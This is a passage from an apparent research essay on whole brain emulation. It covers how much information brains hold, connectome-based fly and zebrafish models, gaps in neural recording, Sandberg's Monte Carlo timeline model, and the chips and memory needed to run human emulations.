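| Human genome | 0.8 gigabytes |

A lifetime of behaviour therefore supplies about one bit for every 6,000 synapses. Nobody could infer the strength of each synapse from this record, because an enormous number of different brains would fit it equally well.

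*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit rate counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a person presses but not how hard. A camera would capture such details, along with posture and facial expressions, though much of this extra data would probably describe muscles rather than memories. Even if it raised the rate a hundredfold, to 1,000 bits a second, a lifetime would come to about 210 gigabytes, less than 1% of 50 terabytes.

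Brain recordings carry more information than records of behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits around 10 bits a second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. An implant that recorded 1,000 neurons through every waking hour would collect about 26 gigabytes in a year, more than ten times the data from a lifetime of behaviour. However, most of that data would describe those 1,000 neurons and the cells that drive them, out of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

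### How much of the wiring is predictable

Modellers would not need 50 terabytes of data if they could predict most of the wiring. Zheng and Meister point out that information can enter a brain only through genes and experience. The genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes, and a century of experience adds less than 4 gigabytes. Together they come to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room for "massive redundancy".

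The human retina shows how a few instructions can produce a great deal of wiring. It has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a neuron's type largely determines which others it connects to. The same small circuit repeats across the retina, and a change to one gene can alter it in thousands of places. If the rest of the brain worked this way, modellers could learn the rules for how each pair of types connects and generate the wiring without tracing every neuron. At the 2023 workshop, Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey proposed a similar method, which would simulate a brain's growth from a single cell using genetic rules and then adjust the resulting standard brain to match data from a particular person.

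The model of mouse visual cortex gives this idea some support. Although it was trained only on neural activity, it could also predict the types of neurons and some of the connections between them. Researchers checked these predictions against the mapped cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

The brain's wiring may be redundant in the sense that a modeller could describe it briefly, but the model would still have to include all of it. Zheng and Meister find little evidence that the brain has duplicate neurons to spare. Many types of fly neuron exist as a single pair, one on each side of the brain, and a small stroke in a person's visual cortex can leave a permanent blind patch.

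The 5-gigabyte total also leaves out chance variation in the wiring. Genes don't fix the exact wiring, as the differences between worms show. Many of those differences may not matter, since the worms all show normal worm behaviour, but each worm's neurons may also have adjusted to the connections they happened to get. If so, wiring that a modeller generated from general rules might not work until the simulated neurons had adjusted to it too.

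Even if a short description of the brain exists, nobody has it in a usable form. A genome can be sequenced cheaply, but no one can calculate a brain from it. To learn the rules of wiring, researchers would have to map real brain tissue, including samples from every region of the human brain, though they might not have to map the whole brain. If 1% were enough, to take an illustrative figure, the estimated cost of a first human map would fall from $240–720 billion to $2.4–7.2 billion. To start finding out how much data a modeller can do without, a group at the 2023 workshop proposed deleting information from artificial neural networks and seeing how much of their function can be restored. The group thought this would take six months and cost about $50,000.

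Modellers could learn the rules of wiring from many partial maps and from other species, then use them to build a working model well before anyone finished a human connectome. It is debatable whether wiring generated from rules would meet the requirement for an accurate connectome. This shortcut would help a generic emulation far more than a copy of one person, because shared rules couldn't supply that person's memories.

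## Whether a wiring map is enough to make a model run

Schons and Rahnev both think people could map a human brain within a few decades, but only Schons expects a working emulation soon afterwards. Much of their disagreement is about translation, the step that turns a scan into a running model, and how much of the information needed for that step is in the scan.

### What a connectome leaves out

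Besides the wiring, a running model has to specify what each synapse and neuron does.

| Missing detail | What it does | Can a scan show it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synaptic strength | Sets how far one synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards firing | Partly; modellers usually assume that more synapses mean a stronger connection |
| Receptor types | Determine whether a chemical signal excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, and how quickly | Hardly at all with electron microscopes; labels in expanded tissue can show some |
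| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Spread beyond single synapses and change how whole groups of neurons respond, for example in hunger | Not where they are acting, or when |
| Electrical junctions | Pass current directly from one neuron to another | Not in the main fly dataset |
| Glial cells | Support neurons and affect their signalling | Their shapes, but not their effects |
| Rules of plasticity | Govern how a synapse changes with use | No; a scan captures a single moment |

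A faithful model may not need everything in the table. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the importance of most of these details is poorly understood, which makes it hard to decide what to measure. Neuromodulators are among the hardest to measure, even in living animals. There are hundreds, and sensors exist for only a small fraction.

### The simplest neuron model

The usual starting point is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs, slowly loses what it has added up, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used it for all 127,400 neurons in their model of a fruit fly's brain, the one to which Eon later attached a body. The voltage v of each neuron follows

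dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

where V_rest is the resting voltage, T sets how fast the neuron responds and leaks, and g is the input still acting on it. That input fades according to

dg/dt = −g / τ

Whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps by

w = (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1) × W_syn

The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. W_syn is the strength of a single synapse. When a neuron's voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage returns to rest.

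| Number | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses between each pair of neurons | Different for each pair | Connectome |
| Sign of each neuron | +1 or −1 | Software that predicts the neuron's chemical messenger from the images |
| Resting voltage | −52 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| Firing threshold | −45 mV | Earlier fly studies |
| Response time, T | 20 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| Fading time of the input, τ | 5 ms | Earlier fly studies |
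| Delay before a spike takes effect | 1.8 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| Pause after firing | 2.2 ms | Earlier fly studies |
| Strength of one synapse, W_syn | 0.275 mV | Tuned by the modellers |

With these values, one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 mV, because its input fades before the neuron has fully responded. A resting neuron is 7 mV below its threshold, so about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same time to make it fire.

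Nearly all the numbers in this model come from the connectome, which shows which pairs of neurons some 50 million synapses connect. The model also uses a few borrowed and tuned values, and it applies each of them to every neuron, even though real neurons vary in all of these properties.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu and colleagues adjusted only W_syn, setting it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons produced about 80% of the maximum firing in MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis to feed. MN9 responded to sugar in every simulation with the correct wiring, but in only one out of 100 when they randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The digital sphinx had no such control, so the shuffling result is much better evidence that the wiring matters.

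The largest test used living flies, engineered so that light would switch on one type of neuron at a time. It covered 106 types from the brain's feeding region. The model predicted that 11 of them would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and was wrong about four.

The model made 101 correct predictions out of 106, but most of these neurons have little to do with extending the proboscis, so a model that always predicted no movement would have got 92 right. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct. Excluding this experiment lowers the figure to 84%, which is probably a fairer measure of what the model can do.

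Some of the model's successes were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food, and experiments confirmed both parts. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from live flies confirmed this. Counting direct connections would not have revealed the difference, because it depends on the rest of the circuit.

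Several of the model's failures seem to follow from details it omits. Its neurons are silent until something drives them, so inhibiting a resting neuron has no effect. It therefore missed a neuron called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed another neuron, Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. When the team disabled a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea alone, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been switched off.

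The guess about receptors matters even more. About a quarter of the fly's neurons release glutamate, which excites or inhibits depending on the receptor that receives it. The team assumed it always inhibits. When they assumed it always excites, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false-alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1% to 16%. By contrast, changing W_syn by 30% in either direction left accuracy at 85 to 88%.

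All this is strong evidence that wiring can predict which neurons take part in a short path from the senses to the muscles, but weaker evidence about the activity of a whole brain. The team don't trust the model's absolute firing rates, and they expect it to do poorly where neuromodulators or constant background inhibition matter. They also cite recordings from the worm in which activity does not spread as its wiring alone would predict.

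### A visual system that learned its missing numbers

Modellers can also let a computer search for the missing numbers. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections from the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. The neurons belong to 64 types, and those of the same type shared a resting voltage and a response time. Each kind of connection between types had its own strength per synapse. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

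The team then trained the network to detect motion in film clips. They used no recordings of neural activity, so they could test the trained network against recordings from 26 earlier studies. They trained 50 versions from different starting points and focused on the ten that detected motion best.

Together, those ten networks correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more to light or to dark for all 32 types where experiments had established the answer. The best single network got 30 right. The networks also identified the fly's two known families of motion detectors, T4 and T5, and largely reproduced how they work.

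The team removed the ingredients one at a time to see which was responsible. Networks with the full wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still reproduced the light and dark preferences, but did poorly on direction of motion. Networks built only from which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring, did poorly even after training. Treating all excitatory types as one type and all inhibitory types as another was about as bad as using random values. So the detailed wiring was necessary, but the model also needed information about cell types and the circuit's task.

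*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a different division of roles in the brain of a fly larva. There, the number and strength of each neuron's connections govern the overall response, while the exact wiring governs how inputs are routed and the patterns of activity in the mushroom body, the insect's centre for learning.

The visual system is an unusually favourable case. Its circuits repeat in a regular grid, so the team could assemble their map from local samples, and researchers already knew that it detects motion. Most of the human brain has no comparable task that a modeller could specify and train a network to perform. The network also did not include electrical junctions or neuromodulators.

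### Many settings fit the same wiring

Even in this favourable case, the 50 networks produced different results. T4c, one of the motion detectors, responds to upward motion in a real fly. In some networks it did the same, in some it responded to downward motion, and in others it had no preferred direction. The average errors of these three groups on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. These differ by about 1% at most, so the task barely favoured the correct direction over the opposite one.

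In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar treated one artificial network as the real brain and trained a second to reproduce its activity. Both networks had the same connections, but their neurons and synapses had different properties. Having the same connections was often not enough to make the second network behave like the first.

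Some of the ambiguity is harmless. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, doubling the strength of every synapse has exactly the same effect as halving the distance between the resting voltage and the threshold, so a modeller who confused the two would still predict every spike correctly. Ambiguity is dangerous when different settings produce the same activity in every situation a researcher has recorded but different activity in a new one.

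Recording a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can suggest which ones to record, according to the abstract of a 2024 van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar on this research. Similarly, choosing only those of Lappalainen's networks in which T4c preferred upward motion also selected the correct behaviour for two of the neurons that feed into T4c. This helps more with emulating mice than people, because even a small fraction of a person's 86 billion neurons may be more than anyone can record.

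Passive recordings also don't show whether two neurons fire together because one drives the other or because a third drives both. Switching on one of the two with light distinguishes these cases. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the fly's wiring to choose which neurons to stimulate when measuring how strongly each neuron influences the others.

Sparse wiring also reduces the ambiguity, since there are fewer strengths to guess. Lappalainen's team tested this with small artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. Reconstructions based only on which neurons connected correlated with the originals at 0.85 when 10% of possible connections existed, but at only 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely wired, which favours emulation, and the last result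 suggests that even crude measurements of synaptic strength would help a lot.

### Models that cannot learn

Neither fly model can learn while it runs. Lappalainen's team trained their network beforehand and then kept its synapses fixed, while the synapses in Shiu's model never change.

A scan can't supply the missing rules for how synapses change, because two identical synapses might be about to change in opposite directions. Modellers often use a rule based on timing, in which a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. The standard form of this rule has four numbers, two for the sizes of the changes and two for how close together the spikes must be. If each of the roughly 600 kinds of connection in Lappalainen's network had its own version of the rule, modellers would need about 2,400 more numbers, over three times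 as many as the training had to find. The motion-detection task wouldn't reveal them, because it involves no learning.

Timing rules are also only part of plasticity. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale whose most complete level includes the growth and removal of connections, and the longest period of learning they consider is measured in years. In every animal they cover, the longest recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than a lifetime. Scanning can't fill this gap either, because nobody can scan the same brain twice.

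These gaps affect a generic emulation as well as a copy of one person, since both have to learn as people do.

### What the fish and the mouse have shown so far

The larval zebrafish should be a better test of this than the fly, because researchers can record most of its brain and then map the same brain. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a recording as a public forecasting challenge. The recording covers 71,721 neurons for two hours, with one image of the brain every 0.9 seconds, while the fish watched nine kinds of visual display. A model is given either the last few seconds or the last few minutes of activity and has to predict the next half minute.

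Most of the models beat simple guesses, but not always by much. One simple guess is that each neuron will respond to a display as it did, on average, when the fish saw it before. When models forecast half a minute ahead from a few seconds of activity, only 53 of 120 runs beat that guess. With several minutes of activity to work from, a model that treated every neuron separately did about as well as models that combined information across neurons. This is surprising because neurons in a brain drive one another. The images are probably too far apart in time to show this influence. In the fly model, an input fades in about 5 milliseconds, while the images of the fish are about 900 milliseconds apart.

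The errors also tended to be larger in the pallium, a region that probably takes part in learning and memory.

None of these models had a map of the fish's wiring. The team had imaged its brain with an electron microscope, but people were still proofreading the map. Google's *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes one forecasting program that had to learn a substitute for the wiring from the fish's brain activity. ZAPBench's results so far therefore show how hard it is to predict brain activity without a wiring map, but not how much one would help.

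In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) had an AI system write and improve programs to predict the activity of 36 neural units in a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. The best program was nearly ten times as accurate as standard forecasting methods on the kinds of display it had trained on. Its accuracy fell sharply on a new kind because it had found statistical shortcuts instead of how the circuit actually worked.

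The researchers then told the AI which units connect, but not how strongly or whether each connection excites or inhibits. This time the best program worked much better on the new display. It also recovered the correct signs and relative strengths of the connections, and its error in estimating how the units affect one another was less than a thirtieth of the earlier program's. So a wiring map without these details can be enough to recover them when combined with recordings. But this circuit had 36 units, all recorded without noise. A real fish has thousands of times as many neurons, and recordings of them are slow and imperfect. In February 2026 the team still described the real fish's connectome as upcoming.

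They also found that low forecasting error can be misleading. When they hid what the fish was seeing, even the circuit's true equations predicted worse than a guess that nothing would change. A contest judged only on forecasts might therefore reject a correct model.

For mammals, the best dataset is MICrONS, which covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Princeton University's *Scientists map the half-billion connections that allow mice to see* describes how researchers recorded activity in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal ran on a treadmill and watched short video clips, then cut the tissue into about 28,000 slices and mapped its connections.

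*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports both wiring and matched activity for nearly 12,000 neurons, about a tenth of those in the volume. It also reports that artificial networks did better at decision-making tasks when their starting connections reflected this wiring. This shows the wiring is useful, but training such networks is far from running the mapped tissue as a model. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, cautioned that "The connectome is not necessarily the neural code." Most of the mapped neurons also still need proofreading, and many of their inputs come from outside the volume.

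### The recording gap

If wiring has to be combined with activity, the next problem is how little activity anyone can record. One measure is the number of neurons multiplied by the number of samples a second, counting no more than 200 samples for each neuron. The best mouse recordings cover about a million neurons, but at only about two samples a second. That comes to

1,000,000 × 2 = 2 million samples a second.

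A complete recording of a human brain would need

86 billion × 200 = 17.2 trillion samples a second,

which is 8.6 million times as many.

| Recording | Neurons | Samples per neuron each second | Total each second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zebrafish in ZAPBench | 71,721 | 1.1 | about 78,000 |
| Best in mice | about 1 million | about 2 | about 2 million |
| Complete mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
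| Complete human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

A complete recording of a mouse brain would need about 7,000 times as many samples as today's best recording. Even the zebrafish recording, which covers most of the brain, collects less than 1% of the samples needed to record the same neurons at the full sampling rate.

Neural recording capacity has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At that pace, reaching the scale of a human brain would take about 60 years. That is probably too optimistic, because they expect physical limits to cap the number of neurons anyone can record at once. Much of the progress also comes from animals whose neurons researchers can engineer to glow. In people, researchers record only in clinical settings and from tiny volumes of brain tissue.

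### Reading function from structure

The proposed way to fill the gap is to learn how neurons behave in animals whose brain activity researchers can record, then apply those findings to brains they can only scan. Researchers would record and stimulate neurons in many flies or fish, map the same animals' brains, and label important molecules such as receptors. They would then train a model to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Given a labelled scan of a larger brain, the model could estimate the numbers missing from the wiring map.

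By 2026 researchers had shown parts of this. Software can predict a fly neuron's chemical messenger from its appearance in electron microscope images, well enough for Shiu's model to work. LICONN can show wiring and selected proteins together in small samples. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used wiring alone to predict that six types of neuron help a fly see shapes by detecting the orientation of what it sees. He offered this as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

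Nobody has yet completed the central step, which is to predict each neuron's properties from a labelled scan of a whole brain and show that the resulting model behaves like the scanned animal. Zanichelli's team call inferring function directly from structure an unsolved challenge. The Carboncopies Foundation stated in December 2025 that no brain has a validated working model, even among animals with a few hundred neurons. At one of the foundation's workshops, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that working backwards from data to function is fundamentally hard and may require new methods based on measuring molecules.

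Rules learned in one species may also fail in another. Shiu's model works best if glutamate inhibits neurons, whereas in mammals glutamate is the main chemical that excites them. A program trained only on flies could get the sign of most human synapses wrong. Labelling receptors would reveal this mistake, but subtler differences would be harder to spot, so modellers would need at least some measurements from mouse and human neurons.

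### An experiment that would settle the question

The decisive test would be to predict the behaviour of a small animal, such as a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, from a scan of its own brain. Researchers would record the animal's brain during many activities, switch selected neurons on and off with light, and train the animal on a simple task. They would then scan its brain and give the scan to modellers. The modellers could learn general rules from other animals' data, but the only information they would get about this animal is the scan.

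Their model would face three tests:

- **Unseen activity.** It should predict how the animal's neurons responded to new situations, given what the animal sensed.
- **Perturbation.** It should predict what happened when researchers switched particular neurons on or off.
- **Learning.** It should show what the animal had learned before the scan, then learn a new task at the same rate as living animals of its kind. The original can't take part in the second half, because scanning has killed it.

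The score would mean little without comparisons. A model with shuffled wiring should do much worse. A model built from another animal's scan should do somewhat worse, and if it doesn't, the individual scan has added nothing. Brains are also noisy, so researchers would need to repeat the same situation many times to learn how well any model could do.

Researchers will be able to do part of this experiment with the ZAPBench fish once its connectome is ready. Its recording includes one kind of display that models are not allowed to train on, and ten minutes in which the fish adjusted how hard it swam, a simple form of learning. But researchers never stimulated its neurons individually, and its electron microscope images show little about its molecules. The $100 million programme that Schons proposes for small animals could pay for the full experiment.

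If a model passed using only the scan and general rules, the date of human emulation would depend mostly on the cost of mapping, and Schons's schedule would be much more believable. If it passed only after modellers had tuned it to recordings of the same animal, emulating a mouse might still be possible, but human emulation would have to wait for a better way to infer function from structure. If it failed even after tuning, either the scan or the neuron model would be missing something important, and Rahnev's estimate would seem less pessimistic.

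## Which step comes last, and whether emulation would arrive suddenly

After a fly or fish emulation passed every test, emulating a person would still require scanning a human brain and finding computers able to run the result. Computing, scanning and translation are unlikely to be ready at the same time, and the slowest will determine when the first human emulation arrives. Which one is slowest also affects what happens next, because the others will keep getting cheaper until it is ready.

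If computing comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller brains, one after another, as computers grew large enough to run them. The first human emulation would take up the biggest machine its builders could afford. It would probably run more slowly than a human brain, and its builders would have no second machine on which to run a copy.

If translation comes last, a human brain scan might sit in storage for decades, as the worm's wiring diagram has since 1986. A single discovery could then turn the scan into a working emulation, and cheap computers could run many copies almost immediately. If scanning comes last, the computers would also be available already, but all the copies would come from the one or two brains scanned by then.

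### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned this reasoning into a calculation. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results spread. Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, set four conditions for a human emulation:

- Computers are powerful enough to run a brain at the necessary level of detail.
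- Some project has the money to buy that much computing.
- A scanner can capture at least one human brain at that level of detail.
- Neuroscientists know enough to turn the scan into a running model.

The first two conditions combine into one date, the year when

M(t) × B ≥ C

where M(t) is the computing power a dollar buys in year t, B is the project's budget and C is the computing power the emulation needs. Emulation then arrives at the latest of three dates:

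T = max(T_computing, T_scanning, T_translation)

| Quantity | What Sandberg assumed |
| --- | --- |
| Level of detail | Centred on the electrical properties of neurons, with a spread of about one level on the 2008 scale |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Computing power per dollar | S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of past data, so growth eventually levels off |
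| Start of serious scanning research | Any year in the 30 years from 2014, all equally likely |
| Time from then to a working scanner | About 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time from then to translation | Much less certain, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation ever arrived, half had it by 2064, and only 2.4% had it before 2040.

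People also quote a median of 2059 from the same paper. That figure comes from versions 1.0 and 1.1, which used a 2001 dataset on computing costs compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. Version 1.2 switched to a 2006 dataset by Koh and Magee, gave a median of 2064, and moved the older results to an appendix. Both medians come from this 2014 model, not from the 2008 roadmap.

| | Versions 1.0 and 1.1 | Version 1.2 |
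| --- | --- | --- |
| Median date, if emulation arrives | 2059 | 2064 |
| Middle half of dates | 2047–2074 | 2053–2080 |
| Computing never becomes good enough | 51% | 20% |
| Computing comes last | 32% | 56% |
| Scanning comes last | 17% | 8% |
| Translation comes last | 51% | 35% |

The two medians are only five years apart, but the step that most often comes last is translation with the older data and computing with the newer data. Both medians exclude the scenarios that fail. With the older data, more than half of the scenarios fail, so the overall chance of emulation never reaches 50%.

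Sandberg also measured what he called overshoot, the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computing could run when the first one arrives. He chose that amount because emulations at about that price could start to compete with human workers. When computing comes last, overshoot must be between 0.001 and 1, because the project's whole budget buys exactly one emulation.

When scanning or translation comes last, nothing caps the number of emulations. The most closely clustered half of the scenarios stay below 1,000, but the upper quarter reaches several billion and the upper tenth reaches 10¹⁶, more than a million emulations for every person alive. These extremes come from scenarios in which the brain turns out to be simple and computing improves enormously before emulation is possible. Sandberg was unsure how plausible they are, and his computing curves give good reason to doubt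 them, because by 2100 their 90% range for computing power per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude.

He advised treating the predictions with great skepticism, since they mostly combine his own guesses. The model is more useful for showing how the order of the steps changes the outcome than for predicting dates.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, praised the effort but disputed its S-shaped curves, in which the price of computing falls to a floor and stays there forever. In the version Hanson read, the price was close to its floor by about 2040. He accepted that physics sets limits and that progress can slow, but he found it implausible that artificial computing would soon stop getting cheaper while it still cost far more than running a mind in a biological brain. He also pointed out that if the money available to a project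 never grows, economic growth must have stopped too.

He was right about the budgets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, fifty times the largest budget in the model. An emulation project might never attract that much, but a permanent ceiling of $1 billion now looks too low.

Removing the floor makes the estimated date later. In an appendix to version 1.2, Sandberg replaced the S-shaped curves with plain exponential growth. Computing then always becomes cheap enough eventually, but it nearly always comes last, and the median moves to 2115 because a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the speed-up after 2000. Changing the shape of one curve therefore delays emulation by half a century in the model, more than any disagreement about scanning does.

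### Steps that forecasts leave out

Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on. Any of the others could be a bottleneck, a slowly developing technology that holds up everything else. He thinks researchers can identify likely bottlenecks even from rough forecasts, and that they would do more good by working on those than on steps that will be ready anyway.

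Adding a requirement to a forecast of this kind can only make the predicted date later, because emulation has to wait for the slowest step. Suppose each technology has an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, independently of the others. The chance that all are ready is 51% with three technologies, 26% with six, and 11% with ten. Real technologies are not independent, since better AI would speed up many of them together, so each added requirement probably lowers the chance by less than these figures suggest.

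*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2014) adds a requirement that Sandberg's formula lacks, a simulated body and environment. This is unlikely to be the bottleneck, as fly modellers already have a working virtual body. The cost of scanning is a more serious omission. Sandberg's model includes a budget for computing but not for scanning, so its average date for a human scanner, around 2040, doesn't account for cost. Current estimates for mapping a human brain start in the tens of billions of dollars, so his 8% chance that scanning comes last is probably much too low.

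Another neglected requirement is the computing needed to build a model rather than run it. Modellers have to fit unknown values to data, often by running a network many times. Zanichelli and colleagues decline to estimate how much computing this takes because the amount varies so much from one model to another. A shortage of computing could therefore delay translation even if there were enough to run the finished emulation.

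### When the missing piece is an idea

Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a similar question about AI in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They were replying to a common argument that cheap, brain-scale computers would lead to human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg summarises their reply in his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If computers are the limit, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford, so its growth will depend on how fast people can build more computers. If software is the limit, computers will keep improving until the missing ideas arrive. By then there will be far more computing than one AI needs, a surplus called a hardware overhang, and its makers can run many copies or very fast ones. Human-level AI should therefore arrive gradually if it comes early, but suddenly if it comes late. Sandberg added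 that the same overhang could build up for brain emulations if the neuroscience stalled.

The argument assumes that more money wouldn't produce the missing ideas much sooner. Sandberg thought that 10,000 researchers probably couldn't do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten, because some insights are rare and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. AI has since turned out to depend more on computing than he expected. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes growth in computing as the key physical trend behind progress at the leading companies.

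Translation, or working out what a neuron does from a scan, fits the 2010 argument better than AI does. Nobody can currently buy a method for it, and testing one involves living animals. If superintelligent AI finds the method, as djbinder expects, the hardware overhang could be especially large, because the world would already have built enormous numbers of chips to run the AI.

### What it takes to run a human brain

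In 2008, estimates of the computing needed for a human emulation ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues narrow this range by estimating the computing needed for two kinds of model, neither of which can form new memories. The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as Shiu's fly model does. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own ion channels, and has synapses that weaken with use and then recover.

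djbinder's memo takes the more detailed model as its starting point. The human brain has about 170 trillion synapses by this count, and the computer updates each one 10,000 times a second, at about eight operations per update:

170 trillion × 10,000 × 8 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

The neurons add only about 2%. The memo estimates that about 209,000 Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, could do all the arithmetic. But the chips would also have to fetch the state of every synapse from memory 10,000 times a second, and moving that much data would take about 9 million chips.

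Most of this work is unnecessary, because a typical neuron in the cortex fires only one to five times a second. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. By the memo's estimate, event-driven updates and lower numerical precision together reduce the arithmetic to what about 5,000 chips can handle, even with learning included. Memory then becomes the limit, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, active or not, and each H100 holds only 80 gigabytes.

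| Memory needed | How the modellers get there | H100s, as the memo rounds them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 3.5 petabytes | Keep every synapse | 40,000 |
| About 2 petabytes | Delete many of the weakest synapses | 20,000 |
| About 1 petabyte | Delete most of them | 10,000 |

Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works after losing that many synapses, so the lower two rows are optimistic. The figure in the top row could also be too low. If the variables that control learning need full precision, the memo estimates that the model would need 4.5 petabytes of memory, which would fill about 56,000 chips.

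Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the links between chips now limit large brain models more than arithmetic does. Peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, but memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold and link speed 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to roughly 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has also lagged. The supercomputer El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

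This undermines one of Sandberg's assumptions. He counted only processing power because he expected computers to have enough storage many years before they were fast enough. If memory is the limit, forecasts based on processing power, like his, will be too early in scenarios where computing comes last.

### How fast the first emulations would think

The memo estimates that an emulation could run at one to five times the speed of a biological brain. The chips must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all of them must finish one step before any can start the next. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic. At five times biological speed, each step must finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for the chips to exchange spikes. At ten times, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short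 for the arithmetic alone.

Nobody has come close to this in practice. The memo's design would have to run at least 65 times as fast as Fudan University's model, with more than three times as many synapses. Much of the expected gain comes from event-driven methods. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that few programs for graphics processors support these methods, and that the methods save less in dense networks that fire a lot.

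If the design works, there would be little reason to run emulations slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* describes Hanson's argument that an emulation running twice as fast needs twice the computing power but about the same memory. When memory determines the number of chips, extra speed adds almost nothing to the cost until the chips have no idle time left between steps. The first emulations might therefore think several times faster than people, but not hundreds of times faster.

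### How many copies the world's chips could run

Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the running stock grew at that rate through 2026, it would reach

16 million × 2.6 ≈ 42 million H100-equivalents.

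At 20,000 chips per emulation, the middle of the memo's range, that is enough for

42 million ÷ 20,000 = 2,100 human emulations.

The full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per copy gives about 1,000 to 4,200 copies. Running that many would use every AI chip in the world, and AI companies would want most of them for other work. One percent of the chips could run about 21 copies. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to run about 87 copies if it had stopped doing everything else.

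These numbers are rough, mainly because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by how many 8-bit operations a chip can do, not by its memory. Epoch AI warns that chips with the same rating can differ in memory. The true number of copies could be higher or lower.

Renting 20,000 H100s to run one emulation would cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each. Judging by the power OpenAI's data centres draw, the emulation would need about 22 megawatts of electricity, as much as 17,000 American homes use. So emulations would be rare and expensive if they arrived today, even though computers large enough to run one already exist.

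The situation changes if the other steps take decades. Computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. That can't continue for long, because spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. A much more cautious assumption is that the stock of chips grows by a factor of 1.3 a year and the cost of running an emulation falls by the same factor. This is close to the rate at which AI chips have historically improved in computing power per dollar.

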